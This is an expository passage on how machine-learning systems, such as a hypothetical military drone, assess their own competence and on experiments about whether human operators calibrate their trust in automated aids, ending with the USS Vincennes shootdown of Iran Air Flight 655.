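Training can make calibration worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the probabilities the model assigned to its answers on multiple-choice questions with its accuracy. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points after the first stage of training and 7.4 points after the later stages that made the model more useful as an assistant. GPT-4 is old, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) describes a continuing cause. Most tests score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer, so developers who train models to do well on them reward guessing.

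A planning tool that is well calibrated on exam questions may still be poorly calibrated in a war. Richard and colleagues pointed out that an agent chooses which sources to query and so determines what information it sees. If it never opens the report that contradicts its plan, its confidence may be reasonable given what it has read and still be far too high. Testers would have to compare its confidence with outcomes for the same kind of task, but many military plans never produce a clear outcome because commanders reject them or the situation changes.

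### Simulating a mission before and during it

A system can estimate its chance of success by simulating the task many times. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, developed this approach with an invented delivery truck that has to evade a pursuer. Someone first defines the worst acceptable result, z\*. The software then compares the simulated results above that standard with those below it:

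score = (U − L) / (U + L)

U is the average amount by which results exceed z\*, counting results below it as zero. L is the average shortfall, counting results above it as zero. The score runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a patrol needs the drone to watch a road for 20 minutes. In eight of ten simulated flights it lasts 25 minutes, and in the other two it lasts only 5. U is 0.8 × 5 = 4 and L is 0.2 × 15 = 3, so the score is about 0.14. The drone succeeds in 80% of the simulations, but the score is barely positive because the failed flights fall so far short of 20 minutes. A patrol that only cares whether the drone lasts 20 minutes would find the 80% success rate more useful than the score.

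The researchers' framework has five factors: the predicted outcome, the quality of the planning software, the accuracy of the system's model of the world, the match between the system's goals and the user's intentions, and past experience. Israelsen and colleagues worked out the first two in detail. The factors have to appear together because one can undermine another. In one simulation, the system correctly predicted a very poor outcome because the planning software had not finished finding a good route. An operator who saw only the predicted outcome might have thought the roads were the problem.

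A forecast also goes out of date when the surroundings change. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) had a simulated robot choose one of three delivery points in an area with craters and dust, and ran 100 deliveries for each method. With a correct map, the robot completed more deliveries when it made a single forecast at the start than when it chose at random, and repeating the forecast did not improve the result further. When the researchers moved the obstacles after the start, a robot that made a new forecast whenever it saw something surprising completed significantly more deliveries than one that relied on its first forecast.

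The test favoured the method because the robot's internal simulator used exactly the same rules of movement as the test environment, so only the map could be wrong. A real drone's simulator will also contain errors about wind, batteries and the enemy.

The researchers measured surprise by adding up the probabilities of all observations less likely than the actual one. If the drone's predicted position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 m, and the drone is 100 m from the predicted point, the result is about 5%. A low result means the prediction no longer matches events, and it triggers a new simulation.

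*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes tests in which a simulated ground robot had to reach a goal within 60 seconds. The robot's model-quality score, which is low when events are surprising, averaged 0.88 over 20 runs when its model was accurate. The average fell to 0.16 when rough ground missing from the model slowed the robot, and to 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked its path. Checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds, but making a new forecast from ten detailed simulations took about 46 seconds. A drone flying at 30 metres per second would cover almost 1.4 km in that time. Faster computers or simpler simulators would shorten the wait, though simpler simulators may also be less accurate.

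A robot can also ask a person whether it is competent in a given place. In *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020), a robot did this when it did not recognise its surroundings. It learned that it could move through corridors but not laboratory rooms, and applied the answer to other corridors. This works if the person knows the answer, but a person is less likely to know whether a system can handle a new kind of camouflage than whether a robot can move through a laboratory.

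### DARPA's competency programme

DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme, announced in 2019, funded some of this research. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence (AI)* describes a plan for three years of research and one year of demonstrations. DARPA's *CAML* lists the programme as complete. The programme aimed to develop learning systems that could report what they can do, the conditions under which they learned to do it and how likely they are to succeed, so that operators could choose a suitable machine and decide how much autonomy to give it.

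According to Israelsen and colleagues, DARPA wanted measures of four things:

- **Coverage:** whether the assessment includes everything that affects competence.
- **Correctness:** whether it identifies the effect of each influence.
- **Fidelity:** whether it predicts the level of competence accurately.
- **Reliability:** whether the system maintains the level that it reported.

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports BAE Systems' results from the second year. BAE trained a neural network to estimate the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car, using half of the 80,000 images it had generated in conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night. A second model learned which conditions affected the network's performance and predicted how well the network would do. Coverage was above 95%. The second model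 correctly predicted the network's pattern of behaviour 90% of the time, and its fidelity ranged from 80% for a coarse summary of conditions to 99% for a detailed one.

These figures are promising for conditions that developers know about. However, the company tested its own system, and all the images came from one simulator with one list of conditions. The results are weak evidence of whether the system would detect a condition missing from that list, and soldiers most need the warning in those conditions.

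These tests measured fidelity with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If a drone predicts success with 90% probability, it scores 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails. A drone that always fails and always predicts failure with certainty gets a perfect score of 0, so testers need a separate measure of how well the drone does its job.

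### When detection is possible in theory

Developers have to build a detector from inside examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended their conference paper of 2022 on whether this can work. They call detection learnable if some algorithm meets this condition:

expected error of the learned detector − lowest possible error ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) approaches 0 as n grows

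Here n is the number of inside examples. The same algorithm must meet the condition for every combination of inside and outside data under consideration.

Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn to detect outside data if the combinations of inside and outside data are unrestricted. One difficulty is that the two may overlap, so the same picture could be either, but they proved that detection can remain impossible even without overlap. For detectors made from standard fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable for all non-overlapping data only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but this offers little practical reassurance, because a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ versions and the theorem guarantees success only as the amount of data grows without limit.

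They concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, but they found realistic cases in which detection is learnable, such as when images from outside the training distribution clearly differ from those inside it in both subject and style.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, were more optimistic. They agreed that a lack of overlap between inside and outside inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. But they showed that detection is learnable if every outside input is more than a fixed distance τ from every inside one. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an outside input, and it wrongly rejects fewer inside ones as the training examples cover more of the inside region.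 Detection is also learnable without such a gap if the inside or outside data follow a sufficiently smooth probability distribution.

An enemy has strong reason to make images from outside the training distribution resemble those inside it, for example by camouflaging a tank as a bush. The theorems don't rule out a useful detector for the drone, but they do show that success with snow or fog is weak evidence that a detector will work against an opponent who studies the training data.

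### Why confident errors remain

An image can stay the same while its meaning changes. Suppose the enemy captures trucks of a type that the drone's own army uses. The drone still labels them "friendly truck" with high confidence, which was correct a week earlier. A detector of unfamiliar images does not flag them because the images are familiar. Conformal prediction also fails because the calibration labels no longer apply.

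Decoys can exploit a competence check that relies on how familiar an input looks. A clean inflatable tank in an open field may resemble the training images more closely than a real tank covered in mud and branches, so a drone could accept the decoy and flag the real tank as unfamiliar.

Slow changes can also escape notice. If the software compares each week's images with the previous week's, the gradual change from summer to winter may never cause an alarm. Comparing every image with the original test set avoids this problem, but the winter alarms then continue until the developers test the drone in those conditions.

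The detector may also miss the same things the classifier misses. Almansour and Tonguz's detectors all used information from inside the classifier they were checking, which is common because it takes little extra computation. If training has left the network unable to distinguish netting from leaves, a tank under netting produces the same features as a bush, and no calculation with those features can reveal the tank.

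Self-assessment by simulation has the same weakness. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledged that the data behind their scores come largely from the system's own version of the task, which may be untrustworthy from the start. They compared this problem to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability because they lack the knowledge to recognise their mistakes.

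### Using independent evidence

The best way to address shared blind spots is to add a check that uses different information. For example, a thermal camera could show that an apparent tank has no warm engine. However, a real tank parked all night may also be cold, and an enemy can put a heater in a decoy.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the drone combines the alarms. Suppose 500 of 10,000 vehicles are outside the envelope, and each sensor's detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, with independent errors. One detector alone misses 50 of the outside vehicles and raises 475 false alarms. If the drone withholds a label when either detector raises an alarm, it misses only 5, but false alarms rise to about 926. If it withholds a label only when both do, false alarms fall to about 24 and 94% of alarms are correct, but it misses 95 outside vehicles.

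It is hard to make detectors fail independently, because conditions such as fog can defeat both an ordinary camera and a thermal one. If both detectors have the same blind spot for 5% of outside cases, a system that raises an alarm when either detector does will miss at least 25 vehicles, rather than the 5 expected if failures were independent. Testers should measure how often the sensors fail on the same vehicle, since separate accuracy figures do not show this.

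Checks against physical context can work even with a single camera. If each pixel covers 10 cm of ground and an object is 70 pixels long, it is about 7 m long, so the label "car" is probably wrong. A heavy vehicle that has crossed soft ground should leave tracks. An enemy can make false tracks or build a decoy of the right size, but each additional check makes the deception harder. The checks also need testing, because an incorrect altitude would make every vehicle appear the wrong size.

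Monitoring groups of images can reveal a change that is too small to detect in any one of them. Suppose a detector flags 5% of images from inside the envelope and 15% of images from outside it. If the software waits for 64 independent images and raises an alarm when at least seven are flagged, it catches 86% of groups from outside the envelope and raises false alarms for 4% of groups from inside it.

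Almansour and Tonguz found a similar advantage with statistical tests that compared groups of 16, 32 or 64 images with reference data. Detection generally improved as the groups grew, but one test caught most changes with only 16 images, while another needed much larger groups. They measured the share of changed groups that each test detected, so the results do not show how often the tests would raise false alarms over ordinary ground. The new images also differed from the training data in several ways at once, so it is impossible to tell which difference the tests detected.

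A drone that sees ten vehicles an hour needs more than six hours to collect a group of 64 images, because the images need to show different vehicles. A single decoy would also have little effect on the group's statistics. A unit could use this kind of monitoring to decide whether to fly the drone again the next day, but a patrol that must act on one label within a minute needs evidence about that particular vehicle.

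## Experiments on whether operators notice unreliable automation

A drone that reports low confidence in a label helps a patrol only if the people reading the report treat the label differently. Psychologists test this by giving people an imperfect automated aid and recording when they follow it. In several experiments, people relied on an aid more sensibly once they knew how reliable it was, especially when a display kept that information up to date. Other displays, including some explanations, made people accept more wrong advice. Many participants were students or members of the public, and the aids often made far more errors than a fielded system should.

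### Questionnaires and acceptance rates

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust a system. In a widely used questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), people rate 12 statements, such as "The system is dependable", from 1 to 7. Other studies use a single question. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), people played a series of games with advice from a "Defense AI" and an "Offense AI", and had 30 seconds for each decision. At the end, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust each AI in future. A rating given after the last game can't show whether a player's trust fell when the advice got worse.

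Researchers can also record what people do. The useful figures are the share of correct advice that people accept, ideally 100%, and the share of wrong advice that they accept, ideally zero. A single acceptance rate mixes the two. Accepting wrong advice is an error of commission. People also make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the aid raised no alert, such as when a patrol drives past a tank that the drone failed to flag.

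### When checking makes the results worse

Suppose the drone labels 90% of vehicles correctly. Its operator catches and corrects 60% of the errors, but also wrongly overrules 10% of the correct labels. If r is the drone's accuracy, c the share of errors the operator catches and w the share of correct labels the operator overrules, the accuracy of the two together is:

r(1 − w) + (1 − r)c = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 87%

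In every 100 labels, the operator corrects six wrong ones and overrules nine right ones, so the patrol would have more correct labels if it accepted them all. Checking improves accuracy only if c/w, the rate of catching errors divided by the rate of overruling correct labels, is greater than r/(1 − r), where r is the drone's accuracy. For a drone that is right 90% of the time, c/w must be greater than nine. The table shows results for the same operator at three levels of drone accuracy.

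| Drone's accuracy (invented) | Accuracy with this operator | Highest overruling rate at which checking still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.7% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 87% | 6.7% |
| 60% | 78% | 40% |

The top and bottom rows use the failure rates assumed earlier for inside and outside the drone's envelope. If 20% of use is outside, the drone alone is right 91.2% of the time. An operator who checks every label in the same way lowers that to 87.4%, while one who accepts every label inside the envelope and checks only those outside it raises it to 94.8%. Both operators have the same eyesight, so the difference comes entirely from knowing when to check.

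In these figures, all mistakes count equally. If accepting a wrong label does five times as much harm as overruling a correct one, the operator who ends at 87% reduces the harm per 100 vehicles from 50 units to 29.

Higher trust is not a success in itself. Suppose a new display makes the operator accept 93% of correct labels instead of 90%, and 80% of wrong ones instead of 40%. Overall acceptance rises from 85% to 92%, and the operator would probably rate the drone higher on a trust questionnaire. But the operator's accuracy falls from 87% to 86% because they accept twice as many wrong labels.

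Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where the AI alone did better than the person alone.

### Deciding whether to fire

Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarised Canadian military research on a device that helps infantry tell friend from foe. A unit on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the device reports "unknown". The target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder, so the soldier has to decide how much to rely on the report.

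Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people use a simulated combat identification system. They varied the system's reliability and told half the participants how reliable it was. Participants had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves. Those who were told it adjusted their reliance on the system more appropriately than those who were not.

The measure of reliance came from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to give one of the answers. A soldier should fire when the view through the sight is at least β times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. Leaving out civilians, and counting only the costs of mistakes, the best value is:

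β = [P(friend) / P(enemy)] × [cost of shooting a friend / cost of missing an enemy]

If 80% of "unknown" targets are enemies, and firing at a friend is as bad as failing to fire at an enemy, the best β is 0.25. Researchers estimate a person's actual β from the shares of enemies and friends the person fires at. Someone who fires at 90% of enemies and 30% of friends has a β of about 0.5, which is above the best value, so that person is too reluctant to fire and relies too little on the device.

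The conclusion reverses if shooting a friend is treated as four times as bad as missing an enemy, because the best β is then 1 and the same behaviour counts as relying too much. Whether this method finds overtrust or undertrust therefore depends on the values the researchers assigned to each outcome. An army would need to agree on its own values before using the method to judge a crew.

Participants who believed the device was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not closely related. Bryant took this to mean that belief affects reliance through trust. The evidence is thin, because with 24 people the measured correlation can easily fall anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4 when the true correlation is zero.

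A later experiment in the project compared ways of displaying reliability. People told friend from foe better with a graphic that degraded as reliability fell. They also relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined the reliability with the identification than when it showed them separately. For the drone, this favours fading the word "tank" as reliability falls over showing a percentage in the corner of the screen.

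### Pilots in icing conditions

Ice on an aircraft's wing and ice on its tail can both cause a stall, but they need almost opposite responses, so a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis may make things worse. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested an aid for this problem on 27 pilots, each of whom flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that diagnosed the icing, and nine had a command display that showed them how to respond.

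The pilots handled the ice better with correct information from either display, but with wrong information they did worse than pilots without an aid. Their performance fell most with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be safer wherever the aid can be wrong. A drone designed this way could report "tracked vehicle, long barrel" and leave the patrol to decide what to do.

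In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether showing pilots a decision aid's current confidence would help them. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an icing aid based on a neural network. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw its current confidence, which changed during the flight. Pilots who saw the current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

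This is some of the best evidence that run-time confidence helps people act, because the participants were professionals and the researchers measured stalls as well as opinions. The sample was smaller than the 840 approaches suggest, with only 15 pilots in each group. The pilots could also tell within seconds that their first response was wrong, because the aircraft kept shaking, whereas a patrol may never learn what the drone mislabelled.

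### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer.

The students at first assumed the aid was trustworthy. Once they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid. Some students had an explanation of why it might err, for example that the shading of a tree can resemble a human shape. These students kept more of their trust and relied on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

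The result makes sense, because the explanation gave a general reason for errors but did not help anyone spot one. An explanation such as "The software sometimes confuses shadows with vehicles" makes a mistake easier to forgive, while "The sun is low, so this label may be wrong" helps the operator identify which label to check. An experiment on one kind of explanation is therefore weak evidence about the other.

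Explanations of individual answers can also mislead. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The AI's help raised their accuracy, but adding explanations did not raise it further.

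### The US Army's transparency experiments

In 2014 the U.S. Army Research Laboratory published Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency, a model of what an autonomous agent should show its operator. The first level covers the agent's goals and current actions. The second adds the agent's reasoning, and the third adds its predictions and their uncertainty.

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested these levels with people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first and a second plan. Its first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions because it lacked information that the operator had, such as the commander's intent. As the display showed more levels, operators chose better plans and trusted the agent more, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload.

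In a study by Wright and colleagues (2016), participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and answering messages. A route-planning agent called RoboLeader suggested changes, and about a third of its suggestions were wrong. Participants who saw the agent's reasons rejected more of the wrong suggestions than those who saw none. But when the researchers added more detail about the reasoning, performance fell and automation bias rose again.

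Operators in Mercado's experiment could detect the wrong plans because they knew something the agent did not. The drone's operator usually has the same information as the drone and less time to study it. Checking was also easy to justify in both experiments. When an agent is right two thirds of the time, operators improve the result if they reject its bad advice at more than twice the rate at which they reject its good advice. When it is right 99% of the time, they must reject bad advice at more than 99 times the rate at which they reject good advice.

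### Robots that report their own competence

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested the kind of robot self-assessment that Conlon and colleagues later applied during missions. In an online experiment, people moved a robot through a grid and could switch at any time between driving it themselves and letting it drive. Before each task, some saw the robot's estimate of how well it would do, which the software computed by simulating the task.

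People who saw the estimate matched the control they gave the robot more closely to its actual ability, and they performed better. Their scores on the trust questionnaire rose only slightly. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would have missed most of the benefit, because people had mainly learned when to trust the robot.

Another approach is to monitor operators' choices and prompt them when those choices look wrong. Okamura and Yamada (2020) had people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone, either by eye or by relying on its automatic detector. When a person's choices suggested too much or too little trust, the software displayed a cue. People who received cues calibrated their trust better than people who did not. But the software could identify wrong choices only because it had the detector's current reliability, and estimating that on a real drone is still an unsolved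 problem.

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports that making automated advice more transparent helped people use it accurately. Feedback intended to calibrate their trust did not help them do so, either on its own or when added to transparency.

### Survey experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, final version 2024), studied far more people in much less depth. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified aircraft, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. Giving up a right answer on an AI's wrong advice shows automation bias. Respondents show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, when they keep a wrong answer despite the AI's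 good advice.

Reliance on AI varied with people's knowledge and experience of it. Those with the least were slightly averse to AI, those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Reliance also depended on how hard the task was, how much people trusted AI in general, and whether the survey described the adviser as highly competent.

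The curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could leave soldiers worse off than no introduction, but the study's design offers only limited support for that conclusion. Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to learn more or less about AI, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. Respondents also read a description of the adviser's competence instead of discovering it through use.

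Dzindolet and colleagues found in 1999 that people tend to neglect an aid whose answer arrives after they have given their own. A drone's label usually reaches the patrol before soldiers have made their own judgment, so the survey may understate how readily they would accept it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and relied on the algorithm more appropriately. They could have been expected to show more bias or less, since officers may want fast answers in battle but also learn about military technology and its responsible use.

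Military education may be the cause, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove it. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey. The survey of the public had ended almost two years earlier, when fewer people had used AI systems, and covered nine countries instead of one. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and mistakes had no consequences beyond a wrong answer.

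Earlier work by Lushenko and Sparrow asked military respondents about their attitudes to AI. According to Kahn and colleagues, the respondents trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight. These opinions concerned hypothetical systems, and an officer with cautious views may still accept a wrong label when tired.

### Why confidence displays do not always help

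Showing an AI's confidence can help people judge when to trust it without improving their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict strangers' incomes with help from an AI. When people saw the AI's confidence, they followed it more when it was likely to be right, but their accuracy did not improve. When the AI was unsure, they had no better information of their own.

Telling operators that the machine is unsure helps when they have another option or source of information, which probably explains much of the disagreement among the experiments. The icing pilots could try another recovery, and Mercado's operators knew the commander's intent. A patrol with binoculars and a clear view can check a label flagged as doubtful, but a patrol behind a ridge with only the drone's picture learns little except that it should be worried.

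### Rare errors and busy operators

People find rare things harder to notice. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searched pictures for a tool among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Improving the drone could likewise cause its operator to overlook a larger share of its errors, because they would be rarer.

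In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants steered a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and watched an automated system that monitored the engines. They detected 33% of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. When watching the automation was their only task, they missed few failures. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which Kahn and colleagues cite, also reported more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

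An experiment in which the aid is wrong a third of the time keeps operators alert, so it may overstate how well they would supervise a good system. An army would still prefer the more accurate drone, because fewer errors can get through even when operators catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an operator catches 80% of errors when 10% of a drone's labels are wrong, but only 30% when 1% are wrong. Two errors per 100 vehicles get through in the first case and 0.7 in the second. But if the accurate drone operates outside the conditions it was designed for, and 40% of its labels are wrong, an operator who still catches only 30% of the errors will miss 28 per 100 vehicles until someone becomes suspicious.

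*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) notes from earlier research that operators with too much to do are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they don't trust it. Training that lowers their trust would not change this, because they have no time to act on their doubts, but removing one of their other tasks might.

Time pressure has a similar effect. If careful checking takes 40 seconds and the drone finds a vehicle every 20 seconds, the operator can check at most half of the vehicles. Even a roughly accurate confidence display is valuable here because it helps the operator choose which vehicles to check.

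### From the laboratory to combat

Few studies closely resemble military operations. In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed research on trust in autonomous weapons. They classified more than half of their selected papers as position papers and only three as surveys, one of them on the attitudes of the American public. Experimental tasks can be very abstract. In Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues' *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, for instance, people used automated help to identify the dominant colour in a picture.

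A simple task is a reasonable way to study how trust rises and falls, but the size of an effect may differ in other settings. Pak (2017) pointed out in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* that even studies whose participants matched the intended users had not compared different areas of technology within one study.

Experiments with soldiers are often small. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes one in which 12 soldiers had to decide quickly whether to engage targets that could be friendly or hostile. In *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) studied 60 command-and-control teams, each with one person and two software agents. Experienced operators accepted significantly fewer inappropriate recommendations than inexperienced ones, and knowing how reliable the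 agents were also helped operators correct them. Researchers are also moving towards current equipment. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) studied recommendations for fighter pilots who control uncrewed combat aircraft.

Experiments run in calm conditions can miss the effects of danger on behaviour. In one of the Canadian experiments, which involved no automated aid, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village. When their instructions warned of a general threat, they reported more hostile contacts and were somewhat more likely to mistake a friend or a civilian for an enemy. Operators who have been warned of ambushes may also be more likely to believe a drone that wrongly labels a truck as a tank.

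In an experiment by Robinette and colleagues (2016), a robot guided 26 people to a meeting room, taking a poor route with half of them. Smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. Everyone followed the robot, including those it had just led badly, and most ignored the marked exit they had come in by. In the same group's earlier computer simulations, many people had stopped using a robot after it made a mistake. An effect found in a simulation can therefore change direction in an apparent emergency, and no ethical experiment can reproduce real combat.

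Military exercises should fill part of this gap, but they are hard to use. Bryant's project budgeted for a field study and explored collecting data at one exercise, but could not directly measure the relevant human performance there. The forward air controllers, who make key decisions about whether a target is friend or foe, were helping to run the exercise and so contributed no data.

### Trust Readiness Levels

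Engineers often rate a technology's maturity on a nine-point scale that NASA began developing in the 1970s. Hobbs and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and other US organisations added a similar scale for trust in autonomous spacecraft. At each level, somebody must find the system's performance acceptable, understandable or both.

| Trust Readiness Level | Who judges | What they judge |
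|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designer | Whether the concept's performance is acceptable |
| 2 | Designer | Whether its performance of the task is understandable |
| 3 | Tester | Whether its performance is acceptable and understandable |
| 4 | Tester | The same, in several conditions, including some that could cause errors |
| 5 | Operator | The same, in a simulated environment |
| 6 | Operator | The same, in a relevant environment |
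| 7 | Operator | The same, in an operational environment |
| 8 | Operator | The same, in several conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | The whole community of operators | Universal acceptance and understanding across such conditions |

The group rates the autonomy itself on a separate scale. High trust in an immature system indicates overconfidence, and low trust in a mature one indicates underconfidence. A programme office could use both scores to see that its drone has passed every technical test but no patrol has tried it yet, or that patrols like a prototype that hasn't been fully tested.

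A weakness in the order of the levels is that operators judge the system in its operational environment at level 7 but don't have to see it in conditions known to cause errors until level 8. A patrol could therefore take the drone on operations before seeing it fail. Testers have examined such conditions by level 4, but the patrol doesn't learn from those tests what a failure looks like.

Acceptance is also the wrong thing to maximise, because operators who all overtrust a system might well judge it acceptable and understandable at every level. Hobbs and colleagues describe a European team's test of a Mars rover in Chile's Atacama Desert. The autonomy performed as expected for several days, and the team learned to trust it with increasingly complex work. That is a sensible way to build confidence, but a few good days are weak evidence of competence and give operators no practice at noticing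 faults.

A stricter test would require crews to catch errors. An approving authority that wanted 95% confidence that crews catch at least 90% of the drone's errors would need to see crews catch 29 in a row. A drone that mislabels 1% of vehicles would make about 29 errors in 2,900 vehicles, so testers would have to plant most of the errors. They would also have to spread the errors thinly over long, busy shifts, because crews who expect one every few minutes will look for it.

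## What systems in service have shown

Evidence about how crews use automated weapons in real danger comes mainly from accidents. Four questions apply to each case: what people had established about the system before fielding it, whether the operation was outside the system's operating envelope, what the operators could see, and what they did. The fullest public records are of two American air-defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot.

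### The USS Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought the Airbus was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines long-range radar, computers, displays and missiles and records its data on tape. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the tapes with the crew's testimony.

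| | What the crew reported | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A military code that Iranian F-14s used | On the tapes, only the code that the control tower had assigned |
| Course | Off its route and moving into an attack position | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, about 3 miles from the centreline |
| Altitude | Falling by 1,000 feet a mile near the end | Rising steadily, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit |

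The mistake began with the identification signal. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The Airbus had taken off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Soon afterwards, the sailor responsible for identification received a military code on a separate device and announced an F-14. He had set the device to the range of the airfield, and the setting did not follow the aircraft automatically. Unusual atmospheric conditions may have carried a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The code never reappeared, but the Airbus remained labelled an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, and nobody else questioned the label.

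The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the sailor who made them had a console that would have shown the altitude rising. Medical specialists who joined the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of what is happening misreads whatever doesn't fit. Three others in the room supported the sailor, though it is unclear whether they reached that view independently. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. He later said he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

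This was not automation bias. The crew disregarded an accurate machine because they trusted one another.

The ship had the Navy's highest readiness ratings before it deployed. Its crew had practised against small boats and missiles, and in one exercise near the Philippines they had to pick attacking aircraft out of ordinary air traffic. But the ship left early and so missed two exercises that ships bound for the Gulf normally completed, and it had never been in combat. The captain had also moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside his own, which left a less experienced officer in the usual post and removed a second check on reports from the consoles.

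The Aegis sensors were working within their limits when the crew fired on Flight 655, but the crew did not have the time that the design was supposed to give them. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense report that Aegis had performed as designed, and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. Its long-range radar normally gives a crew time to work that out. If they detect an aircraft 150 miles away and it closes at six miles a minute, they have 25 minutes. Flight 655 took off so close that only seven minutes passed between its detection and the decision to fire, and the captain knew about it for roughly four of them. He was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, with one of his two main guns jammed.

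The displays made it harder to check whether the Airbus was climbing. Four large screens showed each aircraft's identity, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. For that, an officer had to read a smaller display, and the captain habitually left those to the operators. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci later announced changes to the devices that display critical information on approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

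Senior officers disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the aircraft. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because only 20 to 30 seconds separated the first such report from the decision to fire. An aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked, he reasoned, and this one had come from a military airfield and ignored repeated warnings. Crowe was right that a climbing aircraft could be hostile. But if the captain had learned that one report was false, he would have had a reason to doubt the others, including the one that identified the aircraft as an F-14.

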